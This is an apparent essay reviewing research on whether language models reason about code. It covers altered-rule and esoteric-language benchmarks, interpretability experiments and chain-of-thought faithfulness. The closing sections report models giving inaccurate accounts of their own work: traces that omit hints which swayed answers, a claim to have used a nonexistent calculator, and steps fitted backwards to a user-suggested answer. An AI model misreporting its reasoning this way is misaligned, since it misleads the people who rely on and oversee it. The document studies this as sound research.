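Long programs were much harder. A random generator produced them with deeply nested loops and conditions and a median length of nearly 800 lines. On these programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69% of the time under ordinary rules, 39% with exchanged meanings and 47% with unfamiliar symbols. The fall to 47% can't come from the model applying old meanings, because the unfamiliar symbols had none. Keeping track of so many new symbols over such a long program seems to be hard in itself, and the new symbols also roughly doubled the number of tokens.

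Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models for complete execution traces of the short programs, including every rule applied and every state. The best score was 35%, but a typical trace had 20 steps, and one mistake made the whole trace wrong. A system that was right on 95% of steps, with unrelated mistakes, would complete all 20 correctly 36% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% under ordinary rules and 35% under both altered versions, so the length of the trace seems to have limited it more than the altered rules did.

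An agent would do better to write an interpreter for the altered language and run the program on it than to trace 800 lines by hand. The interpreter would also be evidence that the agent had understood the rules, because it would have to implement each one in a form that works for any program.

### Languages that hardly anyone uses

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) went further and had models write programs in five languages invented as puzzles or jokes. These languages can in principle compute anything Python can, but they look nothing like Python and appear in very little published code. By comparison, 684,596 projects on GitHub carry the label "python".

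| Language | How it works | Labelled projects on GitHub | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A pointer travels in four directions over a grid of characters | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
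| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and kind or rude adjectives determine the numbers | 11 | 2.5% |

The test has 80 problems, with 20 at each of four levels. The easiest include adding two whole numbers, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the problem and instructions for the language, and each program had to produce exactly the right output on six tests. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. In the five obscure languages, the best result was nine problems, which GPT-5.4 solved in Befunge-98, and it needed repeated feedback from an interpreter. No model solved anything above the easiest level in any of these languages.

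Examples and extra attempts made little difference. Adding three solved examples to the request raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Giving GPT-5.4 eight attempts at each problem, with no examples or feedback, raised its score in Befunge-98 from 5.0% to 8.8%.

Sharma and Chopra argue that because the problems are the same in every language, the 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98 measures how much worse the models do outside their training distribution. Their subtitle calls the test an evaluation of "genuine reasoning". A sceptic could go further and conclude that the models never reasoned about the Python programs either, and only reproduced familiar solutions.

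This conclusion doesn't follow, because the problems are the same only in a rather abstract sense. In Python, adding two numbers takes one short line. A Brainfuck program reads its input one character at a time, so "5 7" arrives as the character codes 53, 32 and 55. Each memory cell in the test holds a number from 0 to 255, but the inputs include pairs such as 999 and 1, or −3 and 10. The program has to recognise minus signs, read numbers of any length, add them in pieces and turn the result back into characters, using only eight commands, whereas Python handles these steps for the programmer. Sharma and Chopra note that their difficulty levels describe the method in an ordinary language, and that writing it in an obscure one is much more laborious.

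In an appendix, the paper answers the objection that the languages are simply too hard. It argues that difficulty alone doesn't explain why leading models score near zero, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. It adds that models still do well in less common practical languages such as Rust.

Neither point is very convincing. Many people who can prove difficult theorems would struggle to add 999 and 1 in Brainfuck. Rust is less common than Python, but its designers meant it to be usable, so we can't tell from good results in Rust whether rarity or awkwardness causes the failures in other languages. The GitHub figures also don't fit well with rarity as the explanation, because the models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer labelled projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck.

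Sharma and Chopra accept that they haven't established the cause. They say that doing so would take a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training while keeping the syntax equally complex. They also mention an earlier study of languages derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy in one language, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Models can apparently learn something from examples of an unfamiliar language when it resembles one they know.

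The three solved examples for each language were also among the 80 test problems, so a model could have scored 3.75% just by copying them. Yet most scores with examples were lower than this, and all five models scored zero in Whitespace. Either the models couldn't copy a program that was in front of them, or the examples didn't reach them in a usable form. The zeros in Whitespace are also doubtful because Sharma and Chopra's interpreter rejected any program that contained visible characters, even though, as they explain, the language ignores them. The models often added English text or formatting marks, but the spaces in that text would probably have broken the programs anyway.

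Sharma and Chopra report no human scores, so it is unclear whether people would do better. One of them did write solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the instructions the models received and an interpreter to check the results. This is good evidence that the instructions are enough for a determined person. But Sharma and Chopra mention no limit on how often that person could run a program, while the models got at most five rounds of feedback and couldn't use the web or any other tools. A resourceful programmer might also write a Python program that translates simpler commands into Brainfuck, whereas the models had to return only the finished Brainfuck program.

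GPT-5.4's mistakes suggest that it had some idea of what it was doing. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid code. It typically recognised the kind of method the problem needed but got details wrong, such as being off by one memory cell or sending the pointer the wrong way at a junction. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run.

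So the test is good evidence against the ambitious claim that these models had a general programming skill they could apply to any language after reading its manual once. It is much weaker evidence about whether they reason in Python. The leading developers have since released stronger models. Sharma and Chopra expected scores to rise and planned to add at least 40 unpublished problems in November 2026, because later models could learn the published ones in training.

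### Would people pass?

If lower accuracy on strange-looking code shows that a system doesn't reason, it should show the same about people. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the outputs of 20 Python or JavaScript functions, each less than 15 lines long.

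Some versions of the functions were obfuscated, which means that software had rewritten them to be hard to understand without changing what they do. Companies use this to protect their code from copying and tampering. One method replaces names with meaningless ones, and another uses names that suggest the wrong purpose. A third, control-flow flattening, cuts the program into pieces and uses a counter to decide which piece runs next. The five-line program might become this:

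```
a = 7
b = 3
s = 0
while s < 2:
    if s == 1: b = b + a
    if s == 0: a = a - b
    s = s + 1
print a and b
```

It still prints 4 and 7, but a reader has to follow the counter s to see that the subtraction happens first. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the students and the two best models.

| | Plain code | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened with meaningless names |
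|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 39 | 38 | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 64 | 52 | 57 | 56 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45 | 44 | 34 | 38 | 33 |

The students gave wrong answers for 60% of short, plain functions, and their accuracy fell another nine points on the most heavily disguised versions. The better model's accuracy fell eight points on those versions. Nobody would conclude from the students' results that they can't reason about code, so the model's similar drop doesn't show that it can't.

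Misleading names lowered the students' scores by about two points and the two models' scores by about 11 or 12. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (56%) than with ordinary ones (40%), although a group of 50 undergraduates can't have included many experts. These results suggest that these models relied more than people do on names, which have no effect on what a program does. But meaningless names hardly affected either model, so the failure over "eAJMfVcq" doesn't seem typical of models trained to reason.

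The comparison between the models and the students is only rough. The models' scores appear to be averages over 21 kinds of request, some of them designed to hamper the models with distracting code or a limit of 50 tokens. The largest model had 8 billion weights, and the other five models did far worse than the students.

Le and colleagues also found that models trained to reason tended to have trouble with the same functions as the students, while the other models showed almost no such relationship. They suggest that reasoning models come closer to human sensitivity to complex code. That may be true, but a system can reason without making human mistakes. A system that handled all 20 functions with equal ease would resemble the students less and might follow the code better.

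### Slips and missing abilities

A system can give a wrong answer because it slips in applying a rule (a failure of performance) or because it lacks the rule (a failure of competence). A single score can't distinguish these causes, but testing the system on programs of different lengths can help. A system that applies the right rules but slips on 2% of steps should be right on about 90% of five-step programs and 36% of fifty-step ones, while one that lacks the rules should fail even on the shortest programs.

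Some results don't fit either description. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote their rules in two formal notations. When the operators' meanings were exchanged, QwQ 32B was right on 7% of the short programs with the rules in one notation and 71% with them in the other. To reach 71%, it must have been able to follow the exchanged rules in some form. But someone who had fully grasped that "+" now meant subtract wouldn't forget it because of the notation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would want to know what interfered with the rule, and the habit of reading "+" as addition is an obvious candidate. Confirming that would require looking inside the model.

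Success under new rules is more informative than failure, if the rules really are new. Swapping opposites is a familiar kind of puzzle, so a model's training data might include examples of it. A stricter test would randomly shuffle the meanings of ten symbols, which gives more than 3.6 million possible languages. A model that predicted outputs correctly in whichever language it received would be very unlikely to have memorized that language. Its answers alone still wouldn't show whether it used one general procedure or many partial rules.

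Correct predictions also don't show whether a system understands why a program behaves as it does. When plus and minus swap meanings, the final y is always the starting x with its sign reversed, but a system can work out 10 and −7 line by line without noticing this.

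## What is represented inside models that write code

Researchers can look for the procedure behind a model's answer in the network itself. Anyone who has the network's weights can read every number it computes, change some of them, and see what happens to the output. Asking the model how it got 7 wouldn't be enough to identify the procedure, because a model's written account of its arithmetic can differ from the mechanism that produced the answer.

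### Probes and interventions

While a network processes a program, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, and every layer updates these lists. The numbers are the model's internal activity. Suppose someone wants to know whether the activity at the fourth line of the five-line program, y = y + x, contains the current value of x. They can run the model on thousands of similar programs, save the activity each time and label it with the true value of x. They then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible value v a score:

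score(v) = wᵥ · h + bᵥ

Here h is the list of numbers from the model, wᵥ is a list of weights of the same length, and bᵥ is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The probe predicts the value with the highest score. If it predicts well on programs it wasn't trained on, the activity carries information about x.

The model may still not use that information. The noise of a laptop's fan carries information about how hard the processor is working, but the processor doesn't use the noise. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can intervene by changing the activity and letting the model continue. If they change the activity at the fourth line so that the probe reads x as 5, and the model then predicts a final y of 8, the model was relying on that part of its activity for the value of x.

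### When activity represents something

According to Millière and Buckner, philosophical theories of representation have largely converged on two similar conditions. The information condition, which probes test, is that an internal state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents. The use condition is that this information must guide what the system does, and interventions test whether it does.

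A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee", and a frog that snapped at a bee would have made no mistake. Most theories avoid this result by appealing to the state's function. Evolution selected the state for detecting flies, so it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

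In a network, training can take the place of evolution in giving internal states their functions. If an internal state survived training because tracking the value of x improved the model's predictions, then its function is to track x, and the state is in error when it corresponds to 7 but x is 4.

This suggests a way to investigate mistakes whose cause can't be determined from the wrong answer alone. Suppose a model predicts that the five-line program ends with y at 10, the result of adding the old value of x. If a probe at the fourth line reads x as 7, and changing the model's activity until the probe reads 4 makes the model predict 7, then the model had probably misrepresented x. If the probe read 4 all along, the error is elsewhere, perhaps in the addition.

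### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes an experiment that later work on code followed. It used Karel, a robot from a 1970s teaching language, which moved around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. The programs used five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They had no loops or conditions, so each operation led to exactly one new state.

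Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. In the training text, each program came after five starting grids and the five grids that resulted from running it. The text never showed a grid from partway through a program. They trained a model with 350 million weights from scratch, solely to predict the next token in this text, and then gave it 10,000 new sets of grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote turned every starting grid into the right final grid. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs were correct, and most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

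Jin and Rinard saved the model's activity while it wrote programs, then trained probes on that activity to predict three facts about the robot at each step: which way it faced, how far it was from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. At the end of the model's training, a linear probe was right 63.2% of the time, averaged over the three facts. Two stronger probes, small networks with one and two hidden layers, reached 79.1% and 82.3%. In the second half of the model's training, the accuracy of all three probes rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

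A probe might achieve this without the model representing the robot at all. The model's activity could contain just the starting grid and a list of the operations written so far. A probe that researchers train on the robot's true states could then learn to carry out the operations itself. Jin and Rinard tested this possibility as follows:

1. They kept the programs and the saved activity exactly as they were.
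2. They gave the operations new meanings. In the "flip" version, turning left and turning right changed places. In the "adversarial" version, all five operations changed, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward.
3. They ran the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, which produced new states for the robot.
4. They trained new probes to predict these new states from the old activity.

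If the activity were only a list of operations, a new probe should learn the new meanings about as well as the first probe learned the original ones. If the activity contained the robot's actual state, the new probe would have to extract that state and then convert it into a different one, which should be harder. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
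|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings, so the probes can't have worked out their answers entirely by themselves. Part of the larger drop in the adversarial version may come from having more turns to track, if a probe worked from a bare list of operations, because four of the five operations turn the robot, compared with two originally. The flip version is a fairer comparison, because the robot's path mirrors the original unless an obstacle gets in the way. The drop there is only 1.7 to 5.9 points, though it was statistically reliable and grew as the model's programs improved. The two-layer probe still scored 76.1% in the last column, which suggests that a strong probe can work out a lot for itself. The gaps between the columns are therefore better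 evidence about the model than the 82.3% is.

Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model might just be recalling states it had seen. Every training program had at least six operations, so the training text never showed the result of only one to five. The two-layer probe still identified the robot's direction after those early operations correctly 87% to 89% of the time. But the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five operations to 59.9% after six, the first length for which the model had seen final results, so the model seems to have used both inference and recall.

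This bears directly on Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests, because the model learned part of what the operations do even though nobody equipped it to interpret its examples of inputs and outputs. Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to predict but never changed the model's activity, so their control supports only the information condition and doesn't establish that the model uses the information. The close match between probe accuracy and the correctness of the model's programs makes it likely that it does, but both might have improved for some other reason.

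### A network that learned to follow variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did change the model's internal activity. Their model was much smaller, with 37.8 million weights in 12 layers, and its task was to look up the value of a variable. Here is a shortened program of the kind they used.

```
k = 2
b = 5
j = k
w = j
#w:
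```

The last line is a query for the value of w. The answer is 2, because w gets its value from j, which gets it from k. The real programs had 17 lines, up to four steps between the query and the number, and other chains of assignments that did not affect the answer.

The model went through three phases in training. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right 12% of the time, little better than chance. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which often worked because long chains tended to begin near the top. A sceptic who tested the model at this stage would have been right to say it relied on shallow tricks. Much later, its accuracy rose above 99%, regardless of where the answer was in the program or how many steps led to it.

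To find out how the finished model worked, Wu and colleagues copied each program and changed only the crucial number, for example from k = 2 to k = 6. They ran the model on both versions, then transplanted activity from one place in the run on the changed copy into the same place in the run on the original. If the model now answered 6, that place had been carrying the number towards the answer. In programs that the shortcut couldn't solve, the number moved along the chain one assignment at a time, in deeper and deeper layers. Attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from one token's list to another's, moved it. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reused a procedure rather than learning each step separately.

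Wu and colleagues also found that one part of the model's activity held values and another held names. Swapping only the values between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the names did so 87% of the time. Both conditions for representation therefore have good support. The mechanism also works the same way for any letter and any digit, which is what Shea means by computation that isn't content-specific.

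When the answer was on the first line, the finished model still tended to use the shortcut, sending that number straight to the end. It used the general mechanism only when the shortcut would have failed. So whether this model follows the program or uses a rule of thumb depends on the program, even though it answers correctly in both cases.

Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, point out that pretraining gives a model no explicit mechanism for tracking intermediate states. They leave open whether information spread over many tokens can serve the same purpose. Wu and colleagues' network also started without such a mechanism but learned one, so the lack of a built-in mechanism is no reason to think that a model can't track states. Their task was very narrow, however. It involved no arithmetic, so the model couldn't have handled even the five-line program, and the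 test programs came from the same generator as the training programs.

### Othello and the bag of heuristics

A model trained on the board game Othello shows how hard it can be to say what a network has learned. In Othello, players place pieces on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any of the opponent's pieces that they trap in a line. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained only on lists of moves. Researchers could use probes to read the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. When they altered that activity to change the owner of a piece, the network's next move was legal on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

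This network represents each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so its label for a given piece switches every turn. The simplest probes have to use the same labels. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong ones.

A world model is an internal structure that mirrors the things a system deals with and that the system relies on. Millière and Buckner report that later work on the Othello network, which many people took as the best example of a world model, found no single, consistent method for working out the board. The network seems to use a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but whose combined result is nearly always right. One such rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4. The rule works only in that place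 on the board, and when it is wrong, as it sometimes is, other rules correct it in later layers.

This result, which seems to favour the sceptic, may partly reflect how such networks are built. The Othello network has only eight layers to work out the position after as many as fifty moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would. Applying many rough rules at the same time may be the best it can do. Othello is also small enough for this to succeed, since only about a thousand arrangements of pieces make a move legal. Programs have no such limit, so a set of local rules for code would leave gaps.

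### Maps that don't fit together

Local rules matter less if they add up to something coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose tests of that coherence that don't require looking inside the model. They first explain why checking that a model's next step is legal isn't enough. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, a program that chose columns at random would make legal moves more than 99% of the time without tracking the board, because the columns are hardly ever full.

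Their first test uses two different sequences that lead to the same state. A model that tracks the state should accept the same continuations after both. In code, for example, later lines should run the same way whether x and y became 4 and 7 through the four assignments of the five-line program or were set directly with x = 4 and y = 7. Their second test uses sequences that lead to different states, and a model should accept different continuations after them.

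Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places, and another from random wanderings. They also tested two existing Othello models, one trained on championship games and one on random legal games. They added detours by replacing some of a model's chosen steps with other legal ones. All the figures are percentages.

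| Model and training data | Valid sequences, no detours | Valid sequences, detours at 10% of steps | Recognised that two sequences led to the same state | Correctly told different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Taxi, random wanderings | 99 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 100 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Othello, random games | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 |

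The taxi model trained on the shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time on its ordinary task, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activity 91% of the time. But the model performed badly after a few detours. Anyone relying on the probe alone would have concluded that it reliably tracked its location. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the model trained on random wanderings. That map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A true map with random errors added at the same rate looked far more like Manhattan.

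The test for recognising the same state is very strict, because a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as complete failure. The score also depends on the probability below which a step counts as rejected. For the model trained on random wanderings, lowering that threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised the score from about 50% to 79%, with almost no loss on the other test, so this model's map may be more coherent than the table suggests. But the model trained on the shortest routes did badly at telling states apart at every threshold.

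The most surprising result is in the last row, where a network trained on random games passes these tests almost perfectly. The bag of heuristics came from a network trained in the same way, so a collection of local rules can apparently behave like a coherent board if training covers enough of the possible positions. Championship players avoid most legal positions, so a model trained only on their games rarely sees those positions.

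### Code inside larger models

Studies of models that people use for code are more recent, and their results are less clear-cut. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work that found some of the same mechanisms in general-purpose language models. In one model with 13 billion weights, nine attention heads and one other component were mainly responsible for retrieving the values of variables in arithmetic problems. Every sufficiently large model in two families also attached a kind of internal tag to a thing and its property to link them. Researchers could transfer these tags from one task to another, which suggests that the models use them quite generally.

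Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tried to measure both whether a model's internal activity contained the answer and whether the model could use it. They gave 16 open models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer, they used a linear probe to try to read the answer from the activity at the end of the prompt. They also copied that activity into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the program, and ran the remaining layers. If the second run produced the right digit, the activity must already have held the answer in a form the model could use.

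In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, or about 38% of the network's depth. In the other models the gap ranged from 24% to 42%. Because a probe may be right at an early layer by luck, they also required it to be right for two or three layers in a row, and the main findings held. The model might be able to use the answer earlier than this method indicates, because later layers can draw on the program in a normal run but could not in the second run.

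Chen and colleagues' comparison of matched programs is more convincing. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had found that moving part of a loop outside it reduced accuracy more than their other rewrites did. Chen and colleagues wrote the same calculation once as a loop and once as separate lines. The probe could read the answer at about the same depth in both versions, which diverged only afterwards, as the model turned the answer into a usable form. In some programs, the model had the right answer in a usable form but lost it in later layers. In those cases the model seems to have had the ability to work out the answer, though its wrong output alone would not show this.

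In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) used almost 127,000 files of real code in five programming languages to test whether models represent the role of a variable, such as counting through a loop, adding up a total or holding the best value found so far. In five models with 2 to 12 billion weights, probes identified these roles with an average score of 0.90, where a probe with no information would score 0.50. Giving the variables neutral names hardly changed the probes' scores. But a simple classifier given only the text of the code did nearly as well in some cases, scoring 0.90 to the probes' 0.95 for variables that hold the best value so far.

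Vasson and colleagues then edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, so the edit had some effect on the activity they read. But they still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the old role. Much of what the probes detect may be the general look of code in which such variables occur.

The results of the interventions were weaker still. While three of the models wrote programs, Vasson and colleagues pushed the models' activity in directions associated with a role. This occasionally worked impressively. One model had written a useless program that just returned 0, and with the push it wrote a working search for the most frequent item. But pushes also broke correct programs. When the researchers counted only changes that left a program passing its tests, the chosen directions had no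 clear advantage over random ones. Models may still use roles, because a variable's role depends on several lines that have to fit together, and a constant push at every token is a crude way to change it.

### From small models to large ones

The small experiments show that a network trained only to predict text can learn to track what a program does. They don't establish whether the large models behind today's coding tools do so, and Millière and Buckner call the step from small models to large ones complicated.

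One difficulty is that the random programs used by Jin and Rinard, and by Wu and colleagues, differ from the code people publish. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, models trained on random data were much more coherent than the others. Published code is closer to championship Othello, because programmers mostly write sensible programs and leave out the strange ones the language also allows. This might explain why models do well on ordinary code and badly when "+" means subtract. Reinforcement learning could partly make up for it, since a model that runs its own faulty programs will come across many states that a good programmer would avoid, but none of these studies tested that.

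The amount of training also matters. Wu and colleagues' network used its shortcut for a long time before it learned a better method, and it was learning only one narrow task. A large model learns thousands of constructions at once. It may well have a general mechanism for common ones, such as assignment, and only rough rules for those it has rarely seen. If so, a result about one construction is weak evidence about others.

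Explanations of large models are also much harder to check. In the grid world, researchers knew the robot's true state at every step and could compare it with what the probe found. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) note in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* that there is no established ground truth for interpreting code models in general, so the accuracy of an explanation is difficult to judge. The largest model in Vasson and colleagues' study had 12 billion weights, and outside researchers can't run these experiments on the most capable systems because the companies that have them don't publish the weights.

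Finally, none of the small models had a reasoning trace in which to write intermediate values. A current model that has written "x is now 4" in its trace has less need to carry that value through its layers. A probe at the end of the prompt would miss what the model records in its trace, as Usama and Chang's measurements did.

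## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

The steps a model writes before it answers are much easier to study than its internal activity, because anyone can read them. For the five-line program, a model might write the values of x and y after each line and conclude that the program prints 4 and 7. These steps look like an explanation of the answer and may be one, but such text can play three different roles, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

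### Three roles of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can be part of the computation. For example, a model writes "x is 4", reads this back as input, and uses it to work out y. If someone changed the 4 to a 5 before the model continued, it would use the 5 and write that y is 8.

A trace can also be a report, faithful or not, of how the model reached its answer.

Written reasoning can also be a justification, a set of steps that a reader can check. The steps above are a good justification because the rules of the language support each one, and they would be just as good even if a student had copied them from a friend.

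If a model recalled "4 and 7" from a nearly identical program and then wrote out the steps, the steps would justify the answer flawlessly. But they would be a false report of how the model got it, and they would have played no part in the computation. Conversely, a model could rely completely on notes that no reader can follow, as some people rely on their own shorthand. A justification can show that "4 and 7" is right, but to find out whether the model reasoned its way there, we need to know about the computation, and a report helps only if it is faithful.

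### Why writing steps down helps

A network has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through them in one direction, so a result from a late layer can't return to an early one. But when the model writes that result as a token, the token enters the first layer on the next pass, and the model can use all its layers for the next step. This is why written reasoning helps with problems that need many dependent steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out the mathematics in a 2024 paper that Millière and Buckner cite.

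The network that Wu and colleagues studied used its 12 layers to pass a number along a chain of up to four assignments. The same method would run out of layers on a chain of 500. Some long calculations can be done in fewer consecutive steps by doing parts of them at the same time. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions, but a system that adds pairs at the same time gets 512 sums, then 256, and finishes in ten rounds. A problem is inherently serial if it has no shortcut like this. Computer scientists generally believe that predicting what an arbitrary program will do after many steps is such a problem, although nobody has proved it.

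So if a model solves a long serial problem without recalling or guessing the answer, its trace probably helped produce the answer. This doesn't follow for short problems, because a model may work out the answer before it writes anything. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Internally, the sum pushed the model towards writing 9, but cues that the expression continued also led it to multiply the 9 by 3. The model did both the addition and the multiplication without writing down the sum.

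Researchers can also alter a trace and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (John Pavlus, Quanta Magazine, July 2026) describes a later study of open models, in which between 30% and 60% of the steps in the traces had minimal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. Some of those steps may have been checks, which matter only when an earlier step is wrong.

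### Hints that models don't mention

To test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer, researchers can add a cue to the prompt that might sway the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used cues such as attributing an answer to a supposed expert. According to Young, these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models that write out long reasoning. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

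Young extended this test to 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.
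3. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted option, and its trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and from 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation to 79.4% for the one about the answer key.

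These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. Young also tried a method that accepted any trace containing words that referred to the hint, such as a mention of the professor's view, and had a panel of three models judge the rest. For the professor hint, this method gave an acknowledgment rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the single judge. Nearly all the traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but many then argued for the hinted option on other grounds. Such a trace is hard to classify, because the argument might have led the model to its answer, or the model might have produced the argument to fit an answer it had already taken from the hint.

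Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Anthropic found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model explain the difference. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since any change of wording might change the answer when a model is about equally likely to choose either of two options. In those cases, it would have been accurate to leave the hint out of the written reasoning. This is unlikely to explain most of the omissions, but it is another reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

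The experiments are good evidence that traces often leave out something that influenced the answer. They don't show that the steps in the traces had no influence, since a hint and an argument can both contribute to the same answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues could compare a model's explanation with the mechanism that produced its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. They found two parallel routes inside the network. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together, a total near 92 and a last digit of 5 gave 95.

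Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. These steps justify the answer, since anyone who follows them will also get 95, but they are a poor report of what the network did, because as far as the researchers could see, it hadn't carried anything.

The mismatch makes sense because the model learned the two skills differently. Training favoured any internal method that produced the right sums, but the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, which describe carrying the 1. Other models may use other methods. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in the model Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations of numbers. The method is a little like finding the month six months after August by looking across a circle of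 months. People seldom explain addition this way, so a model that learned from their explanations probably wouldn't either.

The model gave its account of 36 + 59 after it had answered, so the account couldn't have helped it do the sum. Lindsey and colleagues also looked at steps that came before an answer. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it worked from the square root of 64, as its trace indicated. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign in the network that it had calculated the cosine.

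In another version, the model had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the experimenters suggested a different final answer, the model's steps led to that one instead. But changing the suggestion in the square root problem didn't change the model's answer. This comparison distinguishes steps that support an answer from steps that a model has fitted to one.

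Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and it relies on a simplified copy of the network. The model may therefore have done some carrying that they didn't find. The evidence that the model uses its table is stronger. When the model had to predict a journal's year of publication in a text, they replaced the table's entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

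### Traces that don't mean anything

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trace has to make sense to help. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training text gave each maze, then the working of a standard search algorithm, then the correct path. The algorithm lists the squares it considers and estimates how far each is from the goal. Because it follows exact rules, software could check every step a model wrote.

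For other models, they swapped the traces so that each maze came with its own correct path but an unrelated trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes the models solved.

| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
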